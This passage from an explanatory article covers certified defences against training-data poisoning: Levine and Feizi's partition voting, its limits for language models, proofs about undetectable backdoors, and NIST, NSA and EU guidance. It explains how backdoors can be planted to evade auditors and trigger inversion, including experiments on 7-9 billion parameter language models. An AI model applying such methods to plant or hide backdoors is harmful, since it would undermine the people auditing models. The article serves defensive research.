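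Suppose there are 100 models, and for some image 70 vote 9, 20 vote 1 and the other ten are split among other digits. Each polluted sample could at worst turn a vote for 9 into a vote for 1. After 24 such changes the count is 46 to 44, and the answer is still 9. After 25 it is 45 to 45, and the tie goes to the lower digit, 1. The answer is therefore certain to withstand 24 added samples. In general, this number, the certificate, is

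(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The rival that gives the lowest result counts.

Removing a sample has the same effect as adding one. Altering an image can affect two models, because a change in its pixel total may move it to another part. The answer in the example is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 12 altered images. A flipped label counts as two changes in Levine and Feizi's general theorem, but with their pixel-based hash the image stays in the same part, so the flip can change only one vote.

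The user doesn't need a clean training set to calculate a certificate. If the 70 and 20 votes come from models trained on a set with 24 added samples, the answer would still be 9 without them. But the certificate doesn't show whether 9 is correct or whether anyone has polluted the data. It is useful only to someone who can put an upper limit on the number of polluted samples.

The guarantee extends to backdoors because it holds for any input, including a 7 with a white square. If the certificate is large enough, the models give the answer they would have given without the polluted samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

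### The cost in accuracy and computing

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The certificate column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly. The training times are totals for one graphics card, calculated from Levine and Feizi's average times per model.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate for half the test images | Training time |
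|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |

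A certificate can't be larger than half the number of models, so a strong guarantee requires many models, each trained on fewer images. This works quite well on MNIST, because even a model that has seen only 20 digits is right half the time, and the errors of 3,000 such models largely cancel out. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made both the accuracy and the certificate worse. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 70%, with a guarantee against only nine images. That is well below the 94.9% that the ordinary network in Han and colleagues' tests reached on the same dataset.

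Training this many models takes less compute than one might expect, because each image goes to only one of them. The models can also train in parallel. Using the system takes more compute than using a single model, since every answer requires running up to 3,000 models.

None of these systems could have guaranteed even one answer against Pei and colleagues' attack. With 3,000 models, the certificate can cover at most 1,500 relabelled images, and the attack relabelled about 1,785. The vote might still have been right for most 9s, since 70% of the 9s in the training set kept their correct label.

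Levine and Feizi also have a version for flipped labels. All the models start from what can be learned from the full set of images without labels, and each then uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached an accuracy of 89.0%, and half the test images were guaranteed against 392 flipped labels. On MNIST, 3,000 models reached 93.9%, and the corresponding guarantee was 645 flipped labels. This is a much better trade-off between accuracy and protection, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the images, so it offers no guarantee against clean-label samples or triggers.

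Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using every sample in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting can't add much more. According to the conjecture, if a model needs n clean samples to answer accurately, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n polluted ones. Voting would then already be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few samples as possible. The conjecture isn't settled, but it fits the results above, where the guarantees were strongest on the easiest task.

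### Would voting work for a language model?

Levine and Feizi tested only image classifiers, and pretraining a language model this way looks impractical. A guarantee against 250 added documents requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. By the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the original had 13 billion. Such small models would be far less capable, and combining their votes couldn't make up for that.

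Free text also has no fixed list of answers to vote on. The models could vote on each next token, but where many words are reasonable, the votes would scatter and the top token would have only a small lead.

Certified training would be a better fit for fine-tuning a model on a task with a few possible answers, such as sorting messages into safe and unsafe. A developer could fine-tune 500 copies of one base model on separate parts of the fine-tuning data. The guarantee would cover polluted samples in that data, but not a backdoor already in the base model.

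### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the algorithm has full access to the weights and training data.

This doesn't show that somebody who can only pollute the data could do the same. One of their constructions adds a check to the model for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor limited to queries can't feasibly find any input on which the changed model differs from the original. Another construction runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but replaces its random numbers with specially prepared ones. Only this second construction stays hidden from an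 auditor who has the weights, and the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer. Somebody who posts web pages or mislabels images can't change the model directly or choose the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted through data to fall short of this standard because of spectral signatures. They have not proved this, and several attacks get past the statistical filters. Choi and colleagues' seed is a possible remedy for the random-number construction, because it leaves the trainer little freedom to choose random numbers.

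*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use polluted labels to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from as many labelled examples. The attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the model learns it by training on labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

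Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 and four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Both sides then did no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

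The proof is of limited help to an auditor because it concerns working out the rule from known triggers, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko obtained examples by trigger inversion in one experiment, but that search was given the hidden output. The search worked well for triggers made up of a few strings that all had to appear together, but mostly failed when there were ten. The proof also does not cover clean-label attacks, which rely on carefully altered inputs.

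### Official guidance and law

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the main US government reference on these attacks. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance on identifying, addressing and managing them, so it doesn't require anyone to run a particular test.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued more practical advice with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers how to protect the data used to train and run AI systems. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists its three main risks as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. The guidance recommends ten steps for handling data securely, beginning with checks that sources are reliable and that the data stay intact.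 CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) highlights digital signatures for approved changes, records of where data came from, and trusted computing infrastructure.

These measures have the same strengths and weaknesses as hash checks. A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the file was clean when they approved it. The ten steps cover data handling, not generating inputs to test a finished model. They are also recommendations, which CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review.

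The relevant legal duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect training, validation and test data and to keep track of where it came from. The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data.

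Neither article prescribes a method. A provider could use generated test inputs as part of its evidence under Article 15, but could also rely on filtering, records or other measures. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.
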